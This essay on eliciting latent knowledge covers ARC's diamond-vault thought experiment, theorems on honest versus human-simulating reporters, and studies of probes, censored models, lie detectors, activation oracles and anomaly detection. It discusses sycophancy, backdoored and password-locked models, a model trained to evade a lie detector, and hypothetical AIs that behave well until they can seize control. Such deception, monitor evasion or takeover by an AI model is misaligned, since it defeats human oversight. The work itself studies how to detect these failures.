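The penalty on late steps can fail when a robber first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and plans to steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has rigged the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether he will take it. A reporter penalized for late steps can learn to answer "Yes" as soon as either the diamond is safe or people are certain to think so. It will then answer "Yes" before the theft, without checking what happens afterward.

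Checking whether answers fit together seems more promising, because a human simulator's answers can form patterns that no single answer would show. Suppose some plans include a step that looks harmless but helps to corrupt the camera, such as repeatedly reading the same place in the computer's memory. Among these plans, the vault tampers with the camera 49 per cent of the time and protects the diamond 1 per cent of the time. People notice the step but don't see that it matters, so they would expect each outcome 1 per cent of the time.

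The diamond looks safe in about half of these cases. A person who sees this has two equally good explanations, so the human simulator reports tampering in about 25 per cent of all cases and a successful defence in another 25 per cent. It almost never reports both, because either one explains why the diamond looks safe. If the two were unrelated, it would report both in about 6 per cent of cases. The direct translator reports tampering in 49 per cent of cases, a successful defence in 1 per cent, and both in about 0.5 per cent, which is what we would expect of unrelated events. Training could therefore penalise the human simulator for reporting both far less often than unrelated events would coincide.

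A bad reporter could learn to remove the pattern. It would have to identify where people's expectations go wrong, which seems to require running the whole predictor many times. But it might need only a model twice the size of a person's, and if the predictor is a trillion times the size of a person's model, cheating would still take less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues say this argument is far from conclusive, and that there may be a check that honest reporters can pass with much less computation than bad ones.

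Another family of proposals would test reporters during training and reject those that help predict people. A human simulator ought to be rejected because it contains a model of a person. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that would defeat this test, an obfuscated human simulator, which contains the same model in scrambled form. Unscrambling the model could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch, in which case the reporter wouldn't help predict them.

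The contest rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* also required a new method to work in a world with the awkward features of all the counterexamples at once, or to include an argument that some of those features were impossible or couldn't occur together. In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a method that always works is possible.

### What the 2026 theorems prove

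Friedl and colleagues replaced the builder-breaker game with proofs. In their notation, *Y* is the fact the question is about, *D* is the AI's answer, and *pa*ᴰ is everything the AI can observe when it answers. They distinguish the true causal model of the world, *M*\*, from the AI's own model, *M*ᴬ.

An answer is truthful if *D* = *Y*. It is honest if it gives the value that the AI considers most likely, which is the *y* that maximises

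Pr(*Y* = *y* | *pa*ᴰ), calculated in *M*ᴬ.

A football referee can be honest without being truthful. If he relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time, he will sometimes follow a wrong call. He might also overrule a correct call because he has a bad model of the world and wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes. Friedl and colleagues prove that an AI with enough information and capability makes neither mistake. Its best guesses are always right, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

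Getting honesty by rewarding true answers is difficult because the evaluator who gives the reward has only a best guess *E* about *Y*. The AI gets a reward of 1 if its answer *D* equals *E* and 0 otherwise. In the paper's code example, *Y* is whether a program is correct, *E* is the human engineer's verdict, and *D* is the AI's.

Theorem 5.1 covers an engineer who makes learnable mistakes. This means that in some training condition, given what the AI can see, the most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth:

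argmax Pr(*E* = *y* | *pa*ᴰ) ≠ argmax Pr(*Y* = *y* | *pa*ᴰ).

Every AI that earns the maximum reward is then a human simulator. Suppose the engineer approves 70 per cent of the programs that have a certain timing bug. An AI that recognises the bug earns more reward by calling those programs correct. If she approved only 30 per cent, it would earn more by calling them incorrect, so her occasional mistakes do no harm unless the AI can predict them.

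Theorem 5.2 covers an engineer who is always right in the set of training conditions, *S*, but wrong in some condition σ outside it, perhaps because an adversary has written code with flaws too subtle for her. Suppose one goal, *U*, rewards saying what is true, and another, *Ũ*, rewards saying what the engineer would say. The same answers are best for both goals throughout *S*, but the best answers differ in σ. If training does not select among the AIs that do as well as possible in *S*, it may therefore produce the human simulator.

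The theorem shows that training may lead to a bad outcome, but it doesn't give the probability. Friedl and colleagues define training as indifferent between two AIs if, for all the developers know, it could produce either, so a good part of the conclusion is already in the premise. The proof adds that perfect labels don't help, because as long as the evaluator would go wrong somewhere outside training, an AI that copies her can do just as well in training as an honest one.

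The theorem doesn't apply to a training method that favours one of two equally capable AIs over the other. Both reporters would reach whatever level of skill the training requires, so the method has to favour honesty itself, for instance through one of ARC's penalties or through feedback based on what researchers find inside the network. Gradient descent probably also favours some solutions over others, since some are easier for it to find. Nobody has shown which of the two reporters it would favour in a very capable AI.

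*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to steer a model's preferences by adding to each training example a description of how reliable the evaluator was. People later ask the model to answer as if for a reliable evaluator. In a small test, a language model judged a user's answers to one-digit additions, and training often rewarded it for agreeing with wrong ones. The descriptions rated how easily the evaluator was swayed, from 50 to 150 per cent. After training, the researchers set this rating to 0 per cent, which the model had never seen. Averaged over nine runs, it wrongly agreed with the user about 22 per cent of the time, compared with about 48 per cent for models trained without descriptions. In three of the nine runs, however, the model stayed about as sycophantic as before. The test shows that a model can sometimes generalise correctly from bad rewards, but it covered only sums that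 anyone can check.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and the people asking share the same set of variables. This sets aside ontology mismatch, since it would put Ds and Es in the predictor's model from the start. So the tie between the two reporters would be there even if the AI had a perfectly good idea of a diamond. The paper leaves open what it would mean to answer honestly about something with no counterpart in the AI's model.

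Theorem 5.1 also requires that the AI's answer not affect its reward by changing anything else in the world. This is true of an AI that reports the weather, but less clearly true of one whose answers decide which plan people carry out.

### One miss is enough

Even a reporter that is nearly always honest may not be good enough, because the search selects plans that get a high rating. Suppose 1,000 tampering plans outscore every sound plan, and the reporter catches each one independently with probability 0.99. The probability that it catches them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore above 99.99 per cent, in which case the AI will choose a tampering plan. To keep this chance near 1 per cent, the reporter could miss only about 1 tampering plan in 100,000.

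| Tampering plans that outscore every sound plan | Chance that one gets through if the reporter misses 1 in 100 | If it misses 1 in 1,000 | If it misses 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | Virtually certain | Over 99.99% | 10% |

The result depends on the misses being independent. If the reporter either caught every tampering plan or missed every one, with a 1 per cent chance of missing them all, the chance of disaster would be 1 per cent however many plans there were. Misses may also be more common among the plans the search is most likely to select. A reporter that sometimes simulates a person will miss the plans that would fool a person, and those are the plans with the most convincing videos. Someone who measured its miss rate on ordinary plans could badly underestimate the rate among the plans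 with the highest scores.

People could instead weaken the search by having the AI pick at random from the plans that pass, rather than take the best one. With a miss rate of 1 in 100, about ten of the 1,000 tampering plans pass. If 9,990 sound plans also pass, the chance that the AI picks a tampering plan is only about 1 in 1,000. But people would then get an ordinary acceptable plan, and they built the AI to find exceptional ones.

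### Whether narrow questions are easier to answer honestly

Each question in Friedl and colleagues' proofs asks for the value of a single variable, which is about as narrow as a question can be. So asking narrow questions can't guarantee honest answers, but it might still make them more likely.

Asking only narrow questions should certainly improve the labels, because careful people who know what happened will rarely disagree about the answers. To predict how a person would label a value judgement, a reporter has to learn something about that person, which is a first step towards simulating them. It could do well on a narrow question just by learning about the diamond.

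Narrow elicitation might also make the complexity penalty work better. A reporter that answers only one fixed question needs a single entry from the dictionary, whereas a human simulator still needs most of its model of human reasoning to answer that question. This helps if the entry is short, but if "diamond" is like the D with a million cells, its entry could be longer than the whole model of a person.

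The drawback is that a short list of questions leaves fewer answers to compare. The check for suspicious patterns worked only because people could ask about both the tampering and the diamond. Twenty facts give 190 pairs to compare, but three facts give only three pairs. If people could ask just one question, they could still compare the answers across similar situations, but they couldn't see how different facts were related.

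However, a narrow set of questions can still be large. The owner could ask thousands of plain factual questions, such as how warm the room is or where the thief's van is parked, just to check whether the answers are consistent. This restores most of the checks without requiring any value judgements. Whether it makes the reporter honest depends on honest answers being the easiest way to pass, and Christiano and colleagues' best argument so far suggests they might not be for a large enough predictor.

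## What experiments on language models show

The argument that honest answers may take more computation than dishonest ones concerns predictors far larger than any that exist today. With present language models, researchers can test directly whether they can get a correct answer from a model that has it. They can reword the question, retrain the model, or read its activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations to judge whether a statement is true, so it can serve as a reporter for yes-or-no questions.

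### Looking for truth without labels

A probe can't copy human mistakes if nobody gives it any human answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained one in this way. They turned each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and the probe gave each statement a probability of being true, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Training minimised

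(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. A probe could also make this term zero by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises that. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one answer, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent but didn't lower the probe's accuracy on that model.

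The formula doesn't single out truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any property that sorts the questions into two groups can reach a loss of zero. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. The probe did no better than chance at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and in many runs it had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When they added a sentence giving the opinion of someone called Alice on the film, the probe's answers followed Alice's opinion instead of the review, as a human simulator's would.

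Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found the same weakness in a wider range of methods. Their study, partly from the AI company Anthropic, used Llama 3.1 8B and pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong. When the prompt indicated that somebody agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods dropped by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Nearly every method sorted statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact by political leaning, even when prompted to identify the true ones. These methods seem to pick out whatever distinction is most prominent in the model, which is sometimes the distinction between true and false.

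The methods also did badly at showing doubt. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no objectively right answer and so should get middling scores. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, every method was roughly as confident about the politics as about the maths, or more so. A shorter account of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), adds that one method ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

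Someone who asks only narrow questions would never ask about such claims on purpose. But premise 4 of the argument for narrow answers treats an unclear answer as a warning, and with these methods people would often get a clear answer to an unclear question. In real use nobody has the right answers to compare against, so a method could fail without anyone noticing until it did serious damage.

### From questions people can check to questions they can't

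People could instead train a probe on questions they can answer and hope that it also works on harder ones. But the two reporters would again do equally well on the training questions. To see which one training favors, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was Bob. In the addition task, for example, the model had to accept a sum under Bob's name if its first digit was one too high. They trained 96 of these models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 kinds of question.

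They then trained probes on Alice's prompts only. The truth and the model's output are the same on those prompts, so a probe could learn to track either one, but the two differ on Bob's prompts. On a scale where 0 per cent is the score of a probe trained on Bob's mistakes and 100 per cent is the score of one trained on correct answers, the best probe scored 89 per cent on Bob's prompts. It still scored 75 per cent when trained on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The kind of probe that Burns and colleagues invented scored 54 per cent after training on the same easy questions, and only 15 per cent after training on all the questions together, as its inventors intended.

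This is encouraging, because Friedl and colleagues proved only that the tie may be resolved the wrong way, and in these experiments it was mostly resolved the right way. But each probe is a weighted sum of activations, which is much too simple to contain a model of a person, so it could report what a person would believe only if the language model had already worked that out. Bob's mistakes also followed crude rules, and no probe was tested on a model that represented the world in unfamiliar terms.

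The results were worse when Canavan and colleagues tested the methods on sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. They made 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples harmless, because nearly all the examples available in practice would be. They scored each method by how often it rated a random harmless sequence above a random malicious one (the AUROC, or AUC), so guessing would score 0.5. Only one method scored above 0.75, a probe trained on simple labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, ranking about one pair in eight the wrong way round, and only 0.67 with the 8B model. They also tried combining many probes, and mixing labelled easy examples with unlabelled hard ones. Both sometimes helped, but not reliably.

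Adding descriptions of the evaluator to the training examples is another way to get good answers from poor labels. In the small arithmetic test in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, the model agreed with wrong sums 47.4 per cent of the time before training and about 22 per cent of the time after it.

In a second test in the same paper, the researchers did first damage the model, by training Llama 3.1 8B on politically slanted replies, each labelled with its slant. They then asked it for replies with the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training. Another AI judged how evenly the model treated opposing sides.

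| Model | Share of replies judged even-handed |
|---|---|
| Original, before training on slanted replies | 82.0% |
| Trained without labels | 49.8% |
| Trained with the labels shuffled | 49.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% |

The labels offset a little under half of the loss caused by the slanted training. The effect is real, but "Is this reply even-handed?" is a broad question, and the AI that judged the replies came from the same family as the one that wrote the slanted ones. The result is therefore weak evidence that a model will report a fact its evaluators have missed.

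### Facts that a developer has trained a model to withhold

In most of these studies, the researchers had to make the model misbehave themselves. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, instead studied models that were already censored. Chinese developers train their language models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the religious movement Falun Gong. The models often refuse to discuss these subjects or make false claims about them, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently hold at least some of the facts.

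Casademunt and colleagues wrote 90 questions on censored subjects. They used an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini, to collect more than 1,500 facts that belong in the answers, and a different model to check them. They took ten answers to each question and counted a fact as revealed if the answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, one of the censored models, revealed 26 per cent of the facts. After further training on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, it revealed 73 per cent. The extra training contained none of the facts, so the model must have held them already.

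Two methods worked well without retraining. In one, the researchers put 16 ordinary factual questions with correct answers before the sensitive one. In the other, they dropped the usual chat format and had the model continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" gives the answer that a "Chinese AI" would not. Both also worked on three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which, without these methods, had all scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty. But some falsehoods remained whatever the researchers tried. Starting the user's next message and letting the model finish it, which had worked in earlier studies, made the two Qwen3 models less honest.

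It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the model becoming more honest. Filling the prompt with unrelated chat also helped, as did retraining on a standard set of everyday instructions. Casademunt and colleagues think that some of the best methods work by making it harder for the model to hide information. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants the facts. But if the methods work because the censorship is a shallow habit on a dozen subjects, they may not work on a model whose false answers have a deeper cause.

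### Catching the false answers

Just detecting falsehoods would help, since the owner of the vault can refuse a plan without learning what really happened. Casademunt and colleagues gave the censored models their own earlier answers, presented as another model's work, and asked whether the answers were accurate. The models judged this almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini did, even though they had produced the falsehoods themselves.

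Asking the model to confess in the same conversation was less reliable. It worked fairly well for Qwen3-32B, but the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Probes trained on ordinary facts did about as well as asking for the smaller model and worse for the larger one, though they take much less compute to run. The test left out answers on which the measures of honesty disagreed, and those are probably the hard ones.

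A false answer may also be an honest mistake. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tries to tell a model that conceals an answer from one that never had it, and borrows a method from police work. An examiner shows a suspect a true detail of the crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto does this with multiple-choice questions and the model's activations:

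1. He takes questions that the model answers correctly when nothing discourages it, and records the activations at the end of each option.
2. For each question, he subtracts the average for the wrong options from the activations for the right one. The average of these differences is a direction, *w*.
3. For a new question, he gives each option *j* the score *r*ⱼ = *x*ⱼ · *w*, where *x*ⱼ is its activations. He takes the option with the highest score as the one the model recognises.

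One researcher instructed eight models from five families to answer wrongly. His test found the right option 70 to 87 per cent of the time when the models knew the answer, and 28 to 40 per cent when they didn't. Guessing among the four options would find it 25 per cent of the time. He then tested models altered by training, all based on Google's Gemma-2-9b.

| What training had done | Right option found on affected questions | On questions the model never knew |
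|---|---|---|
| Made the model answer wrongly unless a trigger appeared | 85% | 30% |
| Locked its abilities behind a password (other researchers built this model) | 93% | About 30% |
| Removed its knowledge of a dangerous subject | 39% | 35% |

The last row makes the test useful. Christiano and colleagues said they didn't know how to check their signs of knowledge in an arbitrary case, and this test is a practical check for some cases. There is also some evidence that the model uses the direction Dingeto found. When he added *w* to the activations for a wrong option, Gemma chose that option 18.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent when he added random directions.

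The test is less impressive at detecting concealment when nobody knows the right answer. In that case, Dingeto compares the option that the model recognises with the one it outputs. For the model with the trigger, this comparison distinguished concealment from ignorance with an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for a detector that used only the model's outward behaviour. For the model with the password, the AUCs were 0.89 and 0.85.

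Narrow questions seem to suit this test because they have a short list of possible answers, but yes-or-no questions can give misleading results. If a model is hiding the right answer, a probe can find it by reading which answer the model is about to output and choosing the other. Dingeto's two-answer probe seemed to be right 98.5 per cent of the time because it did this, and its accuracy fell to chance once he controlled for it. The owner of the vault would do better to ask where the diamond is and offer several possible places.

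A larger weakness appeared when Dingeto trained a model to defeat the test. The model could still answer correctly when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, it answered wrongly, and its training pushed the recognition signal towards zero. The test then did no better on questions the model knew than on questions it didn't. Dingeto had earlier reported that one version of the test still worked after such training, but he retracted this after finding an error in his measurements. He limits his claims to models that nobody has trained to evade the test.

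### Reporters that answer in words

An activation oracle more closely resembles Christiano and colleagues' reporter. It is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question in ordinary English as input, and writes an answer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained several on about a million examples. These included questions about the instructions the other model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions about which words came just before or after the point where the researchers took the activations.

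They then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. An oracle named the word from the activations 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. On versions of Llama-3.3-70B that followed a coded instruction without revealing it, the oracle scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method. But on one of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did worse than a method that needs no access to the internals, such as having the model finish a sentence that begins "The secret is".

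In another test, the researchers taught models facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracle the activations for a person's name. The oracle correctly answered about 14 per cent of questions about that person with openly available models and 35 per cent with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the open models answered more than 80 per cent of such questions correctly. When a model is not withholding information, asking it can work far better than reading its activations.

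An oracle can also give a right answer for the wrong reason. Activations carry a lot of information about the text the model has just read, so an oracle can reconstruct the text and answer from that. Its answer then adds nothing to what a careful reader would conclude, which is also the problem with a human simulator. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to train oracles not to do this. They took the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and had another AI split it in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that part.

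With this and some other changes, the oracle's overall score on their tests rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. Its score for not inventing details rose from 69 to 85 per cent. Bauer and colleagues still find that oracles frequently make things up, and that people can often learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning.

Asking the oracle several times and accepting only answers that mostly agree filters out many of its inventions. On the secret-word task, the oracle's answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. Bauer and colleagues then drew ten answers and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed on it. Of the accepted answers, 94.3 per cent were right, but the rule discarded four-fifths of the cases. Someone checking plans could follow the same rule and refuse a plan whenever the answers disagree. They would refuse most plans, and about one in 18 of the answers they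 accepted would still be wrong. The rule also helps only with errors that vary from one draw to the next. An oracle that reports what a person would believe could give the same false answer ten times.

### How near this comes to judging plans

For narrow elicitation to work, an AI must answer honestly about what an unfamiliar plan would do, even though a search has selected its plans because they look good. The studies differ in how much of this situation they reproduce.

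| Study | What the questions were about | Why the model might mislead | Did anything search for answers that pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | General knowledge, reviews, short texts | Wrong answers earlier in the prompt, in one test | No |
| Mallen and colleagues | Sums, facts, short texts | Training to err when "Bob" appears | No |
| Canavan and colleagues | Maths, political statements, computer commands | No reason | No |
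| Casademunt and colleagues | Censored history and politics | The developers' censorship | No |
| Dingeto | Exam and quiz questions | Instructions or training to answer wrongly | Yes, when he trained a model to evade the test |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Secret words and instructions, invented people | Training to keep a secret, in some tests | No |
| *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* | Sums, political topics | Rewards for agreeing with the user, or slanted examples | In part: training on sums sought whatever earned the reward |

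The experimenters already knew or could easily look up the answers to almost all the questions. They needed those answers to score the methods, and in several studies they withheld them from the method during training. But this meant that they tested the methods only on familiar kinds of facts. Only the test with computer commands included anything like "What would this action do?", and most methods did poorly on it.

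The models in these experiments also have little reason to mislead. A model that avoids a word because of its training, or accepts Bob's sums, gains nothing if people believe it. Canavan and colleagues note that they didn't test models that might deliberately interfere with the methods. This omission matters more for an AI that wants its plan to go ahead than for the human simulator, which gives false answers without any wish to deceive.

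The last column seems the most important. Somebody deliberately searched for a way past a detector only once, and the detector stopped working. That result covers one probe, and Dingeto's training changed the model's activations directly, whereas a search over plans can change them only by choosing different plans. The arithmetic test is a milder case, and there the correct labels usually helped. This is too little evidence to conclude that every reporter fails under a search. But the good scores elsewhere come from questions that nobody had selected for being hard to answer honestly, so they don't show how well a reporter would do in the vault.

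### An experiment that would test it

A more direct experiment is possible with present models. Suppose an AI proposes ways to speed up a company's database, and people rate each proposal from a forecast of a dashboard that shows speed and errors. Some proposals really make the database faster, while others falsify the dashboard or delete the records that cause delays. The experimenters can run any proposal on a copy of the system and log everything, so they can learn what it does even if the raters can't.

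Researchers would first check that the model accurately predicts what the dashboard will show when a proposal falsifies it, because otherwise the model may have no latent knowledge to report. They would then train a reporter only on proposals that the raters can follow, and exclude some methods of falsification from training entirely. The questions would be few and plain, such as "Does the dashboard show the real number of errors?" and "Are all the customers' records still there?"

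The decisive step would be to search for the proposal rated best after the reporter has answered, and then run it. Testing the reporter on random proposals could be very misleading. Suppose one proposal in 100 falsifies the dashboard and the reporter misses one in 100 of those. A test on 1,000 random proposals would include about ten falsifications, and the reporter would have a 90 per cent chance of catching them all. But a search through 100,000 proposals would include about 1,000 falsifications, and would almost certainly find one that the reporter misses.

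The experimenters should therefore repeat the search with 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 proposals and record how often the winning proposal does harm. If a reporter answered honestly about kinds of falsification absent from its training, and the winning proposals stayed harmless in larger searches, that would be much better evidence for narrow elicitation than any high score on quiz questions.

The experimenters could test the choice of questions in the same way. Some proposals might leave the dashboard and the records alone but send copies of the records to another company. No question on the list would expose this, even if every answer were true. If the experimenters replaced the reporter with the log of what really happened, the raters would have perfect answers to the listed questions. Any harm from the proposals the search then found would be due to gaps in the list, so the experimenters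 could measure it separately from the harm caused by false answers.

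## Whether the AI's aims can be ignored

People can learn what an AI's proposal does by running it on a copy of the database, but they learn little from the test about what the AI will do next month. Suppose the AI wants control of the company's computers and would lose its chance if anyone noticed. Its best course is to be an excellent assistant. It speeds up the database and keeps every record, so the company lets it run the payroll, then the backups, then the security system. People ask narrow questions about the effects of each change over the next few days, and the honest answers are reassuring until the AI no longer needs anyone's permission.

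Narrow questions deliberately leave out the AI's intentions. The idea is that people can judge an AI by the consequences of its actions and ignore its reasons. An AI that waits patiently to act on bad aims is a problem for this idea because, until it is too late, its aims seem to be the only thing wrong with it.

How much the aims matter depends on how the system chooses its actions. Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2022) in the comments on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, explained that he and his colleagues were imagining a search over actions, like the SmartVault's. If people screen every action that such a search picks, a hostile aim can do harm only if a harmful action passes their questions. Most AI systems in use today are closer to a policy, a network trained to choose actions directly. People rate a policy's actions during training and then let it act, usually without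 asking about each action beforehand.

### Asking about the decision to use it

Giving the AI access to the security system is also an action, so people can ask about its consequences. They might ask, "If we put this AI in charge of our computers, who will be able to shut it down in two years?" This is a fairly narrow question, about who can shut the AI down rather than what its aims are. If the AI is going to seize control, an honest answer will reveal that people would be unable to shut it down, and they can refuse to give it access without learning why it would seize control.

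This reply seems right in principle, since aims that never affect what happens can't hurt anyone. But it makes premise 1, that the AI can foresee the consequences that matter, much more demanding. Besides understanding locks and thieves well enough to forecast what a new lock will do, the AI has to understand itself well enough to forecast what will happen if people put it in charge.

An AI's honest answers might not reveal its aims. A clerk who has never been offered a large bribe may honestly say that he would never take one. Similarly, an AI might be disposed to seize control when it gets the chance, without having realized this about itself. If someone asked it about the next two years, it could honestly predict that it would serve well throughout.

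Further training might also change the AI's aims after it answers, so even an honest forecast might not hold. *returning to arc* describes current AI systems as obsessively focused on their immediate task, and considers how training might shift a smarter system towards ambitious long-term goals. Such a system would want people to use it as widely as possible, so it would do whatever made it look good in tests. Training would then reinforce the shift.

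The question about deployment therefore works better against an AI that already has a plan than against one that will form a plan later, because an AI with a plan can forecast its result at least roughly. It is also hard to train the reporter on such questions. There are no past cases of an AI taking over a country, and if the answer is bad, people won't deploy the AI and won't find out whether the answer was right.

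### A good reward and a policy that doesn't pursue it

Christiano and colleagues accept that training on a good reward does not guarantee a policy that pursues it. Suppose honest answers help people score every action in training perfectly. One policy keeps people safe because that is its aim. Another aims to make paperclips, and keeps people safe because it expects developers to replace any policy that scores badly. Both get perfect scores, so training on those scores does not favor the first over the second.

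The two policies are hard to separate for much the same reason as the direct translator and the human simulator: even perfect feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty, as Friedl and colleagues proved. *returning to arc* takes a similar view of AIs that seek reward and AIs that secretly pursue their own goals, and says that people have only crude tools for controlling which kind training produces.

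Christiano and colleagues also worry about knowledge held by a planner inside the model. A network trained to predict or to act may develop a part that chooses between options to pursue its own goals. For example, this planner might work out that a certain email would open a security hole. The rest of the network needs only the result, "send this email". If the reporter has learned to read the part that forecasts events, and that part treats the email as routine, the reporter could translate that part faithfully and still report that the email is harmless.

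In that case even a question about near effects would fail. People would also have to elicit what the planner knows, although the planner may have worked it out during the task instead of learning it in training. For an AI with no separate predictor, Christiano's best guess is to train an extra output that answers questions about the possible consequences of the AI's plan. He says he hasn't thought about this case as much.

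### Usual and unusual reasons

It may be possible to check an AI's reasons without understanding them. In an interview with Filan, an AI safety podcast host, Xu explains ordinary anomaly detection using the example of a factory. The factory may not know every way a part can be faulty, but it can measure its parts, assume the average one is good, and refuse to sell any that differ too much from it. Mechanistic anomaly detection similarly tests whether a model arrives at a new output in the same way as it did in trusted cases.

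Christiano proposed this in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, and noted that it is quite close to the earlier work on narrow questions, which also asks whether things look normal for the normal reason. The difference is that nobody has to put the reason into words. For the diamond, the procedure would go as follows:

1. People collect cases in which the predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond and they are sure that the diamond really stays in the vault.
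2. A computer searches for an explanation of these forecasts in terms of the network's weights and the kinds of input it receives.
3. When the AI proposes a new plan and the forecast again shows the diamond, the computer tests whether the same explanation accounts for it.
4. If it doesn't, people refuse the plan.

Normally, the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps it for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because he designed the fake to match. Even an atom-for-atom copy would fail the test. Atoms usually stay in place because small disturbances don't move them, but here the thief caused a huge disturbance and carefully arranged for it to leave no trace.

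People may not be certain that their trusted cases are clean, so ARC allows for a few bad ones. In the simplest version, the diamond can appear safe for *N* separate reasons, which occur in the trusted cases with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ (where *n* = *N*). People don't know which reasons are bad, but they believe that all the bad ones together make up at most a small share, *ε*. A set of reasons *S* could then include all the good ones if

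sum of *p*ₖ over *S* ≥ (1 − *ε*)(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ).

Suppose *ε* is 0.1 per cent, so a set has to explain at least 99.9 per cent of the trusted cases. The test flags a new case if even one such set fails to explain it.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases | Share explained by all other reasons | Flagged in a new case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | 10% | No |
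| A guard stops the thief | 9.99% | 90.01% | No |
| The camera receives a false image | 0.01% | 99.99% | Yes |
| The AI uses a defence it has never used before | 0% | 100% | Yes |

The test catches the false image even though the trusted cases include a few false images. But it also flags the new defence, which may be exactly what people built the AI to find. Common mechanisms can also cause false alarms if there are very many of them. In ARC's example, a billion equally common mechanisms keep the picture stable and *ε* is one in a billion, so the test would flag every one of them. In a real network, the reasons would not be so clearly separate.

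### The AI that waits for day 50

Filan described a patient AI to Xu. It checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50, and tries to take over from day 50 onwards. Suppose training covers the first 40 days and people then use the AI until day 60. The AI would behave faultlessly throughout training, then try to take over while people were using it.

Xu replies that any good explanation of this behaviour has to mention the check. Someone who looked inside the AI and saw the instruction to take over would want to know why it had never done so, and the reason is that the check "Is it before day 50?" came out true every time. On day 50 the check comes out false, so the old explanation no longer applies and the alarm goes off before the AI has done anything. This works even if nobody knows what the AI was about to do or that it had a hostile aim.

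Christiano gives a similar answer for an AI that deliberates each time about whether to tell the truth or turn on people. If it always decided in training to tell the truth, an explanation could replace the deliberation with the fixed answer "tell the truth" and account for the trusted cases just as well. That explanation would not account for a lie, so the test would flag the lie.

Filan wasn't fully convinced because, described in general enough terms, the AI does the same thing on day 50 as on every other day. It takes over if it can and otherwise waits. Xu called this an extremely valid objection. A more detailed description would distinguish day 50 from day 40, but it might also distinguish harmless days from each other. For example, an AI trained only on dates before 2024 would encounter a new value on 1 January 2024, and a test that flagged every new value would flag that day even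 if it were harmless.

Xu thinks false alarms are manageable if the new cases come from the same range as the trusted ones. With a million trusted cases, an event that happened in none of them is probably rarer than about one in a million, so flagging every such event would cause few false alarms. This doesn't help when the world changes. Xu hopes that an AI that has learned to add would still count as working the same way when it adds larger numbers than it has seen before, and that a journalist AI would too when it reports a new kind of coup. Whether they would count depends on how "the same way" is defined, and nobody has a definition yet.

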